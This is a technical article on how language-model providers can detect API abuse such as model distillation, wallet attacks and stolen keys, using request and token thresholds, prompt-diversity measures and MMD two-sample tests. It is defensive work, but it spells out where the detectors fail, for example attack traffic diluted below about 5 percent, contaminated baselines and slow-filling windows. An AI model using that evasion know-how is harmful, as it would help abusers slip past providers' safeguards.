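| Peer group | Covered once it has a group | Alerts until it joins a larger group | Few alerts if its peers are as busy |
| Blend of own and peer history | Starts at the peers' level | Repeated alerts if the baseline lags | Alerts at first, then few |

For most providers, the blend is probably the best default, with a high fixed number as a backstop for new accounts.

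### Counting requests, tokens or money

All these methods work on any quantity, and the number of requests is not always the best one. Agents have weakened the link between the number of requests and how much a person uses the service. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a research agent among Microsoft's workplace products made an average of 9.38 model calls for each user message, across 17 million calls in eight days. Ordinary workplace chat made 2.49, across 104 million calls in one day. If a company's staff switched from chat to the research agent and asked as many questions as before, the company's request count could nearly quadruple.

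The extremes are much higher. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 1% of tasks needed at least 86 calls after the first, and 1% of sessions had more than 1,100 calls.

Two agents that do the same kind of work can also produce very different counts. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) compares two research agents. Open Deep Research runs about 20 searches at once on average, each followed by a model call that summarises the results. A single question could therefore meet the ten-requests-a-minute condition in Elastic's Azure rule. DeerFlow summarises several results in each call, so it makes fewer calls with much longer prompts.

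Counting tokens corrects for prompt length, but a raw count would mostly measure how often earlier text in a session was resent. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, about 96 percent of input tokens were cached text of this kind, which providers sell at roughly a tenth of the normal price.

Weighting tokens by price gives a better measure of use. According to the totals from Zhu and colleagues, a cached token cost about a tenth as much as a new input token, and an output token about five times as much:

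weighted tokens = new input + 0.1 × cached input + 5 × output

Suppose the company that sorts 3,000 emails a day uses 500 new input tokens and 20 output tokens for each. Each email is then 600 weighted tokens, and a day's traffic is 1.8 million. A coding call with the median values from Zhu and colleagues (875 new, 119,000 cached and 214 output tokens) is about 13,800 weighted tokens. The company's daily traffic therefore equals about 130 coding calls by cost, which one programmer could make in an hour or so. It equals 13 coding calls by raw tokens and 3,000 by number of requests.

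Spending is also very uneven. The median coding session in the same data cost $0.61, the mean was $9.70, and one session in a hundred cost at least $178. A cost threshold of ten times the mean would still flag more than 1 percent of these honest sessions. In *SMetric*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in two hours of traffic from a commercial coding agent on Alibaba's service, where a quarter of the sessions used more than 80 percent of the tokens.

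The best quantity to measure depends on the type of abuse. The victim of a wallet attack or a stolen key loses money, so cost is the natural measure. Someone collecting training data wants responses, so the number of requests and output tokens is more relevant. A collector who asks short questions may never spend enough to reach a cost threshold.

A provider could also count how many sessions an account starts. An agent's later requests repeat the earlier messages, and *SMetric* uses the number of those messages to tell whether a request opens a new session. It does this to assign requests to servers, but the same check would help count sessions. The sessions from Zhu and colleagues averaged about 82 calls, so 1,000 coding calls would typically come from about 12 sessions, while 1,000 separate training questions would start 1,000 sessions. The company that sorts emails would also start a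 new session for each email, so this count mainly helps to clear programmers of suspicion.

A provider has to recalculate its threshold as customers' habits change, whatever it counts. In the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median response shrank from a few hundred tokens to under one hundred, so an output-token threshold set at the start of the year would have been too loose by the end. Customers who joined later also tended to send longer prompts.

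### Tools that set the threshold automatically

Amazon CloudWatch can estimate a normal range for any metric, such as requests per hour. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the model trains on up to two weeks of data and accounts for trends and for hourly, daily and weekly patterns. The customer sets the width of the range in standard deviations, and the default is two. A new model can take up to three hours to show a range and up to two weeks to train fully.

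Two weeks of data include only two Mondays, so the weekly pattern is estimated from very little data. The default range is also narrow. If hourly values followed a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of them would be above the range, or about 16 hours a month for a single metric. CloudWatch lets customers exclude unusual periods, such as a product launch, from the training data. But it retrains after sudden changes, so lasting abuse could become part of the normal range.

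A range for the company's total traffic doesn't show which user caused a spike. Barking Iguana's *Detecting Misuse of a Public GenAI Assistant*, a practitioner's post written with help from a language model, works through an invented case on Amazon's Bedrock. It recommends a scheduled search of the logs that counts requests by user and raises a separate alarm for each user. Each search returns at most 500 users, in alphabetical order unless the query sorts by count, so the busiest user could be missing from the results. A company could also define a custom CloudWatch metric for each user, at extra cost, to get thresholds based on each user's own history.

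Cloudflare handles web traffic for other companies, and its *Volumetric Abuse Detection* counts each session's requests in 10-minute periods over the past seven days. It uses the spread of those counts to recommend a per-session limit for each endpoint, which is an address that handles one kind of request. It also shows the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles but advises against using any of them alone, because outliers could cause false positives. When Cloudflare has low confidence in a recommendation, it advises customers to log violations before they start blocking.

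The threshold is the same for everyone, so a steady heavy user will regularly exceed it. Separate limits for each endpoint help a website, where people reset passwords less often than they log in. They help less with a language model, because summaries, code and training questions may all go through the same endpoint. Customers can partly make up for this by setting a separate limit for each subscription plan, which treats users on the same plan as a simple peer group. Cloudflare presents the feature as protection against "blatant volumetric abuse", and it is unlikely to catch much else.

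Microsoft Sentinel comes closest to a blended baseline. According to Microsoft's list of anomalies, it compares each user with the user's own history, a peer group and the whole organisation, using baselines of 10 days to 6 months depending on the activity. The list covers sign-ins, administrative changes and data transfers but includes no anomalies specific to language models, so a company that wants this kind of threshold for model requests will probably have to build it from its own logs.

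## How to measure prompt diversity and set a threshold on it

A measure of prompt diversity can distinguish a thousand copies of one prompt from a thousand different questions, which a count threshold can't do. The measures that need the least compute check whether prompts match exactly, and those that need the most compare their meaning.

### Counting different texts

The simplest measure is the number of distinct prompts. The system puts each prompt through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short, random-looking number, and keeps a set of the numbers it has seen. Identical prompts always produce the same number, and different prompts almost never do. Dividing by the number of requests gives a ratio between 0 and 1:

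distinct ratio = distinct prompts ÷ requests

With 8-byte hashes, an account with 2,000 distinct prompts needs about 16 kilobytes of memory, and one with 10 million needs about 80 megabytes. For very busy accounts, a provider can estimate the count with HyperLogLog, an algorithm that never stores the hashes:

1. Hash the prompt into a string of bits.
2. Use the first 11 bits to pick one of 2,048 registers, which are small counters.
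3. Find the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits.
4. If that position is higher than the number in the register, store it there.

Only one hash in 512 has its first 1 in position 10 or later, so a register that holds a 10 has probably received several hundred different prompts. A repeated prompt has the same hash as before and changes nothing. The programmer antirez, who wrote the database Redis, compares this to tossing a coin and noting the longest run of heads. The estimate combines all *m* registers:

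distinct prompts ≈ 0.72 × *m*² ÷ (sum of 2^(−value) over all registers)

With *m* registers, the typical error is 1.04 ÷ √*m*, or about 2.3 percent for 2,048 registers. *HyperLogLog* (Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues) reports that 2,048 registers take 1.5 kilobytes and can count more than a billion distinct items. The estimate is unreliable while many registers are still empty, so programs usually count small sets another way.

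A provider can also merge sets of registers by keeping the largest value in each position, for example to turn 24 hourly counts into a daily one or to get a single count for a group of linked accounts. If five accounts each send 1,000 distinct prompts, the merged estimate will be near 1,000 if they all sent the same prompts and near 5,000 if they shared none.

### One template, 1,000 prompts

Suppose a shop's software sends 1,000 requests like this one, each with a different order number:

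"Write a polite reply to the customer with order number 48213 and explain that the parcel will arrive two days late."

Exact counting gives 1,000 distinct prompts and a ratio of 1, the highest possible. If the system first replaces every number with a placeholder such as NUMBER, it counts 1 distinct prompt and the ratio falls to 0.001.

Simple pattern matching can mask numbers, dates, email addresses and web links with little computation. Names are harder to mask because software has to infer from context whether "Rose" is a customer or a flower, and it will sometimes be wrong.

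Masking can also remove differences that matter. Somebody might collect answers to a thousand arithmetic problems as training data, but masking could turn the problems into one prompt if only their numbers differ. Masking does little when the changing part is ordinary prose. The company that sorts customer emails sends the same instruction with a new email each time, so 1,000 requests remain about 1,000 distinct prompts after masking.

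Compressing the prompts is another way to find repetition with little computation. A program such as gzip replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so repetitive prompts shrink more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that, on news summaries, compression captured much the same information as slower methods that count overlapping phrases. That paper divides the original size by the compressed size, so a high score means repetitive text. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses the inverse ratio, so a high score means varied text.

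Gzip can detect repeated text only if the earlier copy is within about 32 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 tokens of English. Coding assistants typically resend far more than that with each call, so gzip would miss most of the repetition between two of their prompts, even if the prompts were identical.

### Grouping near-duplicates

Near-duplicate grouping can match prompts that differ in a few words, without a list of what to mask. The system breaks each prompt into overlapping sequences of words or characters, called n-grams, and compares the sets:

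Jaccard similarity = n-grams in both prompts ÷ n-grams in either prompt

Jaccard similarity ranges from 0 for sets of n-grams with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Comparing every pair of prompts is slow, since 1,000 prompts make 499,500 pairs. MinHash replaces each set with a short signature. It hashes all the n-grams in a prompt and keeps the smallest hash, then repeats this with other hash functions. For each function, the chance that two prompts have the same smallest hash equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matching positions in two signatures estimates that similarity. With *k* hash functions and a true similarity of *J*, the standard error is √(*J*(1 − *J*) ÷ *k*), or 0.0625 for 64 functions and a similarity of 0.5.

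The next step finds pairs worth comparing. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes how its authors cleaned a collection of Somali web pages, splits each 64-number signature into 16 bands of 4 and compares two texts only if at least one whole band matches:

chance of comparison = 1 − (1 − *J*⁴)¹⁶

This is over 99.9 percent for texts with a similarity of 0.8 and about 2.5 percent for texts with a similarity of 0.2. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), another paper on cleaning training data, then groups texts that match directly or through other texts, much as a provider links accounts.

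SimHash is an alternative that gives each text one fingerprint, often 64 bits long. Similar texts have fingerprints that differ in only a few bits.

The result depends heavily on the settings. The next table applies three published combinations to the shop's prompts. The third comes from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a stricter threshold to remove repeated training samples.

| Source of the settings | N-grams | Threshold | Similarity of two shop prompts | Groups among 1,000 |
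|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SomaliWeb v1* | 3 words | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1,000 |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 5 characters | 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.91 | 1 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 7 characters | 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 1,000 |

Short prompts cause the disagreement. Changing one word in the middle of a prompt of *W* words affects three of its 3-word sequences, so the similarity is (*W* − 5) ÷ (*W* + 1). This reaches 0.8 only when the prompt has at least 29 words, and the shop's prompts have 21. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) adds a second test, which divides the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracts the result from 1. The shop's prompts score at least 0.95 on that test.

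Banding also saves much less time on templated traffic. At a similarity of 0.73, the first row's settings would still compare more than 99 percent of the pairs, then reject all of them. It makes sense to mask the prompts and drop exact duplicates before looking for near-duplicates.

*Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that paraphrases and translations can have a low Jaccard similarity. The sorted emails do too. If each prompt contains the same 75-word instruction and a different 300-word email, two prompts share 73 of about 673 word sequences, a similarity of 0.11, so grouping leaves roughly 1,000 groups.

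### Entropy and embeddings

A count of groups says nothing about their sizes. Suppose one account sends 1,000 prompts twice each, while another sends one prompt 1,001 times and 999 others once each. Both have 2,000 requests, 1,000 distinct prompts and a ratio of 0.5. Entropy separates them:

entropy = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all groups)

Here *p* is the share of requests in each group. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of groups, which is the number of equally sized groups that would have the same entropy. The first account has 1,000 effective groups and the second has 63. Entropy takes very little computation once the requests are grouped. It is a better indicator of a wallet attack on a busy account than the distinct count, because the customer's own traffic keeps that count high.

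The most expensive measure compares meaning. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of several hundred numbers, called a vector, so that texts about similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

average distance = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts

There is no need to compare the pairs one by one. If every vector has length 1 and their average has length *a*, then for *n* prompts:

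average cosine similarity = (*n* × *a*² − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1)

Running the embedding model once per prompt therefore takes almost all the compute. This measure should show that the sorted emails are all about customer service, even though their wording differs.

However, the average may not vary much between sources. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, a related score based on embeddings ranged only from 0.667 to 0.702 across articles, human summaries and the output of six models. News summaries are more alike than API prompts, so the range for prompts may be wider, but a provider should check this on its own traffic before relying on the measure.

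| 1,000 requests | Distinct texts | Distinct after masking | Near-duplicate groups (5 characters, 0.80) | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt repeated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shop template | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Sorted emails | 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | Fairly small |
| Unrelated questions | 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | Large |

### Text resent with every call

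Most of a prompt may repeat earlier text, because programs resend the conversation so far along with a system prompt (the program's standing instructions). *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) compared traces from several kinds of software in blocks of 16 tokens. In one set of coding-agent sessions, which averaged 46.8 model calls each, 98 percent of the blocks that the model read had appeared before. *DualMap* (2026) found that 76 percent of requests in a trace of tools and agents, and 48 percent in a trace of conversations, shared at least half their text with the start of an earlier request.

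Counting distinct prompts by exact match overstates diversity in sessions that resend earlier text. Each call contains everything in the previous call plus something new, so 47 calls count as 47 distinct prompts even if the programmer typed one instruction.

It has the opposite effect on measures of similarity. In the coding sessions that Chen and colleagues studied, about 3,700 tokens (roughly 2,800 words) of system prompt and tool descriptions recurred from one session to the next. Two prompts that share an opening that long but end in unrelated 50-word questions have a Jaccard similarity of 0.97, enough to count as duplicates even at the strictest threshold in the table. Embeddings can be even worse at telling such prompts apart, because many small embedding models process only the first few hundred tokens. These would all come from the shared opening, so every prompt would get the same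 vector.

The remedy is to measure only the new text in each prompt. In a chat, that is usually the user's latest message. In an agent's session, the new text may be a tool's output, so the first user message of each session is a better choice. A provider can also remove whatever opening a prompt shares with the account's earlier prompts. It has to learn these openings for each account, because customers mostly write their own. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that users in Alibaba's production traces rarely shared openings with one another. Among business customers, 97 percent of the reuse of openings came from single requests, in which a program sent a fixed system prompt with new data each time.

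Removing shared openings works only if the repeated text comes first. A research agent in the data from Chen and colleagues put the same brief after different openings, so the brief would count as new each time. In a wallet attack, the prompts are identical, so removing the shared opening leaves nothing to measure. The system should also keep an exact count of whole prompts.

Some providers already record how many input tokens came from the cache, which is a rough measure of repetition. Nixon and colleagues found that most requests reused either almost none or almost all of their input, which makes it fairly easy to tell a continued conversation from a new one. Providers can use this count without storing or reading prompts. But it understates repetition when a cache entry expires or a request goes to a different server, so a change in the count may reflect the provider's equipment rather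 than the customer's behavior.

### Neither high nor low diversity proves abuse

Microsoft has an alert for identical requests because they may come from a wallet attack, but they may also come from a program that keeps retrying after an error. A monitoring script that sends "Are you working?" every ten seconds makes 8,640 identical requests a day and does no harm beyond the cost of those requests.

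Distillation can also involve high or low prompt diversity. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes copying a model's general abilities, which takes prompts from many fields and usually a larger budget, from copying one valuable skill, for which the collector can focus on prompts that use that skill. Anthropic gives an example of the second, a prompt that opens "You are an expert data analyst" and asks for conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless alone, but Anthropic describes variations of such a prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

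The same collector can switch between varied and repetitive prompts. In its September report, Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used those that worked in a larger campaign, whose prompts were probably much more repetitive.

Legitimate work produces these patterns too. A collector who sends one instruction with 1,000 different customer-service problems would score nearly the same on every measure in the table as the company that sorts emails. Companies also check models with fixed sets of questions, called test suites. A suite of 500 questions has a distinct ratio of 1 on its first run and 0.1 after ten runs. In an experiment in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, harmless groups of accounts working through a standard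 set of maths problems triggered a monitor in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as distillation did.

Diversity is therefore most useful for detecting change. If the email company's traffic suddenly consists of one prompt repeated 5,000 times, or of questions about chemistry and poetry, the change is worth investigating, whatever the cause.

### Why the ratio falls as the window grows

The distinct ratio depends on how many requests it covers. The more prompts an account has already sent, the more likely the next one is to be a repeat. If an account draws at random from *K* equally likely prompts, the expected number of distinct prompts after *n* requests is:

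distinct prompts = *K* × (1 − (1 − 1 ÷ *K*)^*n*)

The table shows this for a help service with 5,000 possible questions and 2,000 requests a day.

| Window | Requests | Distinct prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 500 | 476 | 0.95 |
| 1 day | 2,000 | 1,650 | 0.82 |
| 4 days | 8,000 | 3,990 | 0.50 |
| 30 days | 60,000 | 5,000 | 0.08 |

The customers' behaviour is the same in every row. An alert set to trigger below 0.5 would never trigger with a one-day window and always trigger with a 30-day one. If the service became four times as popular, its daily ratio would drop from 0.82 to 0.50 even though people asked the same mix of questions.

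Real text also tends to score lower when it is longer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* scored a sample of news articles by their share of distinct phrases, with a higher score meaning more diversity. The full articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences, averaging 76 words, scored 3.04. The paper recommends always reporting length with such scores and mentions fixed-size samples as one way to control for it.

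For prompts, the easiest solution is a window of a fixed number of requests, such as the account's last 500. If the logs cover a longer period, a provider can calculate how many distinct prompts a random sample of *m* requests would contain:

expected distinct prompts ≈ sum of (1 − (1 − *m* ÷ *n*)^*c*) over all distinct prompts

Here *n* is the total number of requests and *c* is the number of times a given prompt occurred. For the help service, a sample of 500 would contain about 476 distinct prompts, whichever row of the table it came from. The correction also clearly distinguishes the two accounts that each had a ratio of 0.5. A sample of 500 would contain about 438 distinct prompts for the account that sent every prompt twice, and about 251 for the account that mostly repeated a single prompt.

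Entropy needs the same treatment, because 500 prompts can't have an effective number above 500. The average embedding distance doesn't need it, because two randomly chosen prompts are equally far apart on average whatever the sample size, though a small sample makes the average less certain.

### Setting the threshold

One way to derive a diversity threshold from past traffic is:

1. Remove resent text from each prompt, mask the changing fields, and group near-duplicates.
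2. Divide the account's history into blocks of 500 requests and calculate the effective number of groups in each block.
3. Find the 1st and 99th percentiles of those numbers.
4. Raise an alert when a new block falls outside that range and the request count is also unusual.

If an account's blocks normally have an effective number between 180 and 260, a block with 3 suggests a loop or a wallet attack, and a block with 450 suggests a new product or a stolen key with many buyers. A rule with only a lower threshold would miss the block with 450. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* reports that two-sided thresholds also helped several research detectors.

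The upper threshold should not use the exact distinct ratio, because any program that puts a date or an order number in its prompts already has a ratio of 1, which cannot go higher.

Estimating a 1st percentile takes at least 100 blocks, or 50,000 requests. The email company would collect those in 17 days, but a customer who sends 50 requests a day would need almost three years. Small accounts need a threshold from a peer group, preferably one whose members do the same kind of work.

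Measuring diversity over a fixed number of requests also makes the time to an alert vary. A loop that sends ten requests a second fills a block of 500 in 50 seconds, while the small customer takes ten days. A sudden rise in the small customer's request count would reveal a stolen key much sooner.

### Privacy

Measuring diversity doesn't require keeping the prompts, but many of these calculations are easier if they are stored. Prompts can contain medical questions, passwords and unpublished plans, sometimes from people who don't know that the provider holds them. Anthropic says some of the conversations that Chinese companies relayed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. But Anthropic could describe those conversations only because it had access to them, and it argues in the same report that providers need to retain some data to identify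 misuse.

Hashes let a provider count repeats without storing text. The privacy policy at Alibaba's cloud business barred Wang and colleagues from collecting raw prompts, so the collection software hashed every four consecutive tokens with a random value called a salt, then replaced the hashes with consecutive numbers. Identical passages still had identical numbers, so the researchers could measure repetition. Each trace had its own salt, so nobody could use the numbers to match prompts between the December 2024 and February 2025 traces.

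Hashes of whole prompts show only whether two prompts are identical. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, so masking has to happen before hashing. Hashing short pieces of each prompt makes partial overlap detectable, but it also reveals more about the structure of the text, such as which passages are common and which prompts share them.

A hash also doesn't protect text that somebody can guess. Anyone who knows the shop's template and the salt can hash the prompt with each of the 100,000 possible five-digit order numbers and look for matches in a fraction of a second. The salt therefore has to stay secret. Changing it every day limits the damage from a leak, but then the provider can't count distinct prompts over a month. Using a different salt for each account prevents comparisons between customers, but then the provider can't see that 50 linked accounts are sending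 the same prompts.

Embeddings preserve similarity of meaning, so they reveal more about the prompts. Anyone with the same embedding model can search the stored vectors for prompts about a particular illness or company, and software trained for the purpose can often reconstruct much of a short text from its vector. A provider should protect stored embeddings as carefully as the prompts.

The most private option is to calculate the measures as requests arrive and keep only the results, such as the number of distinct prompts and the effective number of groups in each block. An analyst who gets an alert can see that an account's diversity fell from 200 to 3, but can't see which prompt it was repeating. If the provider changes its masking rules, it also can't recalculate old results and must build a new baseline from later traffic.

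## Comparing a batch of prompts with normal traffic

The topics of an account's prompts can change completely while their diversity stays the same. Suppose half of the prompts are normally about code and half about email. If a thief uses the account's key to send questions that are half about chemistry and half about poetry, the request count, the distinct ratio and the average embedding distance could all stay the same. A detector has to compare the new prompts with the old ones to find the change.

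A two-sample test checks whether two batches of prompts differ by more than chance would explain. Here one batch is recent traffic and the other comes from a record of normal traffic.

### PRADA and SEAT

Earlier detectors of model copying compared a customer's queries with one another. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built one for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as types of road sign. It works in four steps:

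1. For each new picture, find the distance to the most similar earlier picture from the same customer in the same category.
2. After 100 distances, discard any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve.
4. Raise an alert if the statistic is below a threshold.

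The copying methods of the time started with a few real pictures and altered them in steps of a controlled size, so many distances were almost equal and the bell curve had spikes. On handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 detected one such attack after 120 queries, about 20 queries after the attack switched to altered pictures, with no false alarms.

Detecting attacks was harder with road signs. A threshold of 0.87 avoided false alarms but missed one attack entirely. Raising it to 0.94 caught that attack but caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached. Juuti and colleagues concluded that it may not be possible to deploy PRADA reliably in every setting.

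PRADA also works poorly when the attacker sends ordinary photographs. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the distances between such photographs followed a bell curve nearly as closely as those between honest queries. Their detector instead compares each account's latest queries with the pictures used to train the model. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) also used the training pictures as the reference, and could raise an alarm after 50 queries. Training data is a sensible reference for a model trained only on road signs, but a general language model's training text covers almost anything a customer might ask about, so past traffic is more useful.

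SEAT, a detector from 2021, flags accounts with an unusual number of similar query pairs. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), it measures similarity with an encoder that was trained on examples altered to fool it, a method called adversarial training. In its original tests on images, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of honest accounts.

Neither PRADA nor SEAT transferred well to text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, by Liu, Guo and Dong, applied each detector's original rules to text prompts. PRADA flagged 51.6 percent of normal streams and 49.0 percent of attack streams, so its alerts did not help distinguish the two. SEAT flagged 14.3 percent of normal accounts and 15.0 percent of attack accounts.

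### The maximum mean discrepancy

Liu, Guo and Dong replace these rules with a two-sample test that Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed for comparing any two sets of data. The similarity of two prompts depends on the distance between their embedding vectors:

similarity = e^(−distance² ÷ (2 × width²))

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The width sets how quickly it falls with distance. Liu, Guo and Dong average the results for four widths, ranging from half the median distance between normal prompts to four times that distance.

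The test statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD²:

MMD² = average similarity within batch A + average similarity within batch B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The averages within a batch leave out each prompt's similarity to itself. If both batches come from the same distribution, MMD² is zero on average, though a single result may be slightly above or below zero.

In the invented example below, two prompts have a similarity of 0.9 if they are on the same subject and 0.1 if they are not. Normal traffic is half code and half email, so pairs of prompts in a batch of it have an average similarity of 0.5.

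| New batch | Average similarity within it | Average similarity to normal traffic | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half code, half email | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All code | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Half chemistry, half poetry | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| All chemistry | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 95 percent normal, 5 percent chemistry | 0.463 | 0.48 | 0.003 |

The batch of chemistry and poetry is exactly as varied as normal traffic, but its MMD² is far from zero. The mixed batch in the last row is much harder to detect, because diluting attack traffic reduces MMD² by the square of its share:

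MMD² of a mixed batch = (attack share)² × MMD² of a batch of pure attack traffic

At a share of 10 percent, only a hundredth of the original signal remains. At 5 percent, only one part in 400 does.

The complete detector works like this:

1. Set aside 80 percent of the normal prompts as a reference pool and keep the rest for testing.
2. Draw two batches of 1,500 prompts from the pool and calculate their MMD². Repeat this 1,000 times.
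3. Use the 95th percentile of those 1,000 results as the threshold.
4. For each incoming window of 1,500 prompts, draw 20 batches of the same size from the pool, calculate MMD² against each, and average the 20 results.
5. Raise an alert if the average exceeds the threshold.

No step needs examples of abuse, which most companies don't have.

### Results on fourteen pairs of datasets

Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on fourteen pairs of prompt sets, one set of attack prompts and one of normal prompts in each pair. The attack prompts came from four published methods of copying a model. One method generates medical questions, another puts questions from SQuAD (a public question-answering dataset) into a template, and the other two rely mainly on text from Wikipedia. The normal prompts included film reviews, news items, SQuAD questions and medical conversations with a chatbot.

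They also adapted six older methods to the same embeddings and kind of baseline. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each prompt is from the centre of normal traffic, allowing for how widely normal prompts spread in each direction. DATE scores unusual wording, CAP measures how much of the embedding space the prompts cover, and pseudo-class energy compares prompts with clusters of normal ones.

| Method | False positives | Detection, 5% attack traffic | 10% | 25% | 100% |
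|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

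MMD has by far the fewest false positives and the best detection from 10 percent upwards. Mahalanobis distance detects more at 5 percent, but it flags one normal window in seven.

Detection rates varied widely between pairs. With 5 percent attack traffic, MMD detected every window for two of the pairs and only 4 percent for two others. In both of these hard pairs, the attack prompts and the material behind the normal questions came from Wikipedia. With 10 percent attack traffic, MMD detected at least 99 percent of windows for twelve pairs but only 61 and 51 percent for the two hard pairs.

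MMD was not the best choice for every pair either. When the normal prompts were news items, Mahalanobis distance caught 98.7 percent of windows at the 5 percent level, with 0.7 percent false positives, while MMD caught 28.0 percent. A provider with enough normal traffic for testing should try both.

### Why the 95th percentile did not give 5 percent false alarms

The detector flagged 0.3 percent of normal windows, although a threshold at the 95th percentile would be expected to flag about 5 percent. The threshold comes from single comparisons between two batches, while each window's score is an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less than a single comparison.

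In a single comparison, chance affects which prompts are in the window and which are in the reference batch. Averaging the scores over 20 reference batches removes most of the variation from the reference batches. For large, independent batches, the standard deviation of the averaged score is about 54 percent of that for a single comparison. A threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the mean for single comparisons is therefore about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean for averaged scores. If the averaged scores follow a bell curve, about 0.1 percent of windows of normal traffic would exceed it.

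The study's measurements support this explanation. With one reference batch per window, the false positive rate was 5.3 percent, almost exactly as expected. It was 0.3 percent with five batches, 1.1 percent with ten, and 0.3 percent with twenty.

The low false positive rate is therefore partly a side effect of calculating the threshold and the score differently. A provider that wants a particular false positive rate should calculate both the same way, by averaging each normal window's scores against 20 reference batches and setting the threshold at a percentile of those averages. Otherwise, changing the number of reference batches to save computing time could also change the number of alerts.

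### Window size and other settings

Window size had the largest effect on detection. On five of the pairs, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 prompts raised the detection rate from 1.2 to 74.4 percent when attacks made up 5 percent of traffic, and from 4.8 to 93.6 percent when they made up 10 percent. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.2 percent.

When both batches come from the same distribution, the random variation in MMD² is inversely proportional to the window size. The signal is proportional to the square of the attack share, so an attack with half the share needs a window four times as large to be equally detectable. By this estimate, attack traffic would have to make up about 19 percent of a 100-prompt window to be as detectable as 5 percent of a 1,500-prompt window.

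Large windows fill slowly, though. A customer who sends 50 requests a day needs a month to send 1,500, and an average account in Moonshot's relay would need 250 days. The provider could fill windows faster by combining accounts, but attack traffic would then make up a smaller share of each window. If that share were 1 percent instead of 5 percent, the window would need about 37,500 prompts instead of 1,500 to give the same signal, and normal traffic would have to stay stable while it filled.

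Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5 percent attack traffic from 74.4 to 83.6 percent and raised false positives from zero to 1.6 percent. Detection at this level also depended on the embedding model, ranging from 52.0 to 72.1 percent across five models and all fourteen pairs. Reducing the reference batches from 20 to five cut the time to process 300 windows from 94 to 55 seconds with little effect on accuracy, so five is probably enough.

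Four of the older methods detected more attacks when they used both a lower and an upper threshold. Averaged over all five levels of attack traffic, detection rose by 22.8 percentage points for DATE, 30.4 for PRADA, 39.4 for CAP and 44.3 for SEAT. The second threshold also adds false alarms. For example, SEAT's false positive rate rose from 7.0 to 13.0 percent.

### Attack traffic in the baseline

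These tests used a reference pool assumed to contain only normal prompts. A real provider takes its baseline from past traffic, which may include undetected abuse. Liu, Guo and Dong therefore added attack prompts to the pool and recalculated the threshold.

| Attack traffic in the baseline | Normal windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack traffic flagged | Windows with 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
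| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

With 5 percent contamination, the detector flags most normal windows and almost none of the windows that match the contaminated baseline. The pattern follows from the dilution formula, because MMD² depends on the difference between the two shares:

MMD² = (attack share in window − attack share in baseline)² × MMD² of pure attack traffic against pure normal traffic

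In the table's four cases with a difference of five percentage points, the detector flagged between 57 and 63 percent of windows. In the two cases with a difference of ten points, it flagged 90.0 and 93.9 percent. A flag doesn't indicate which side has more attack traffic.

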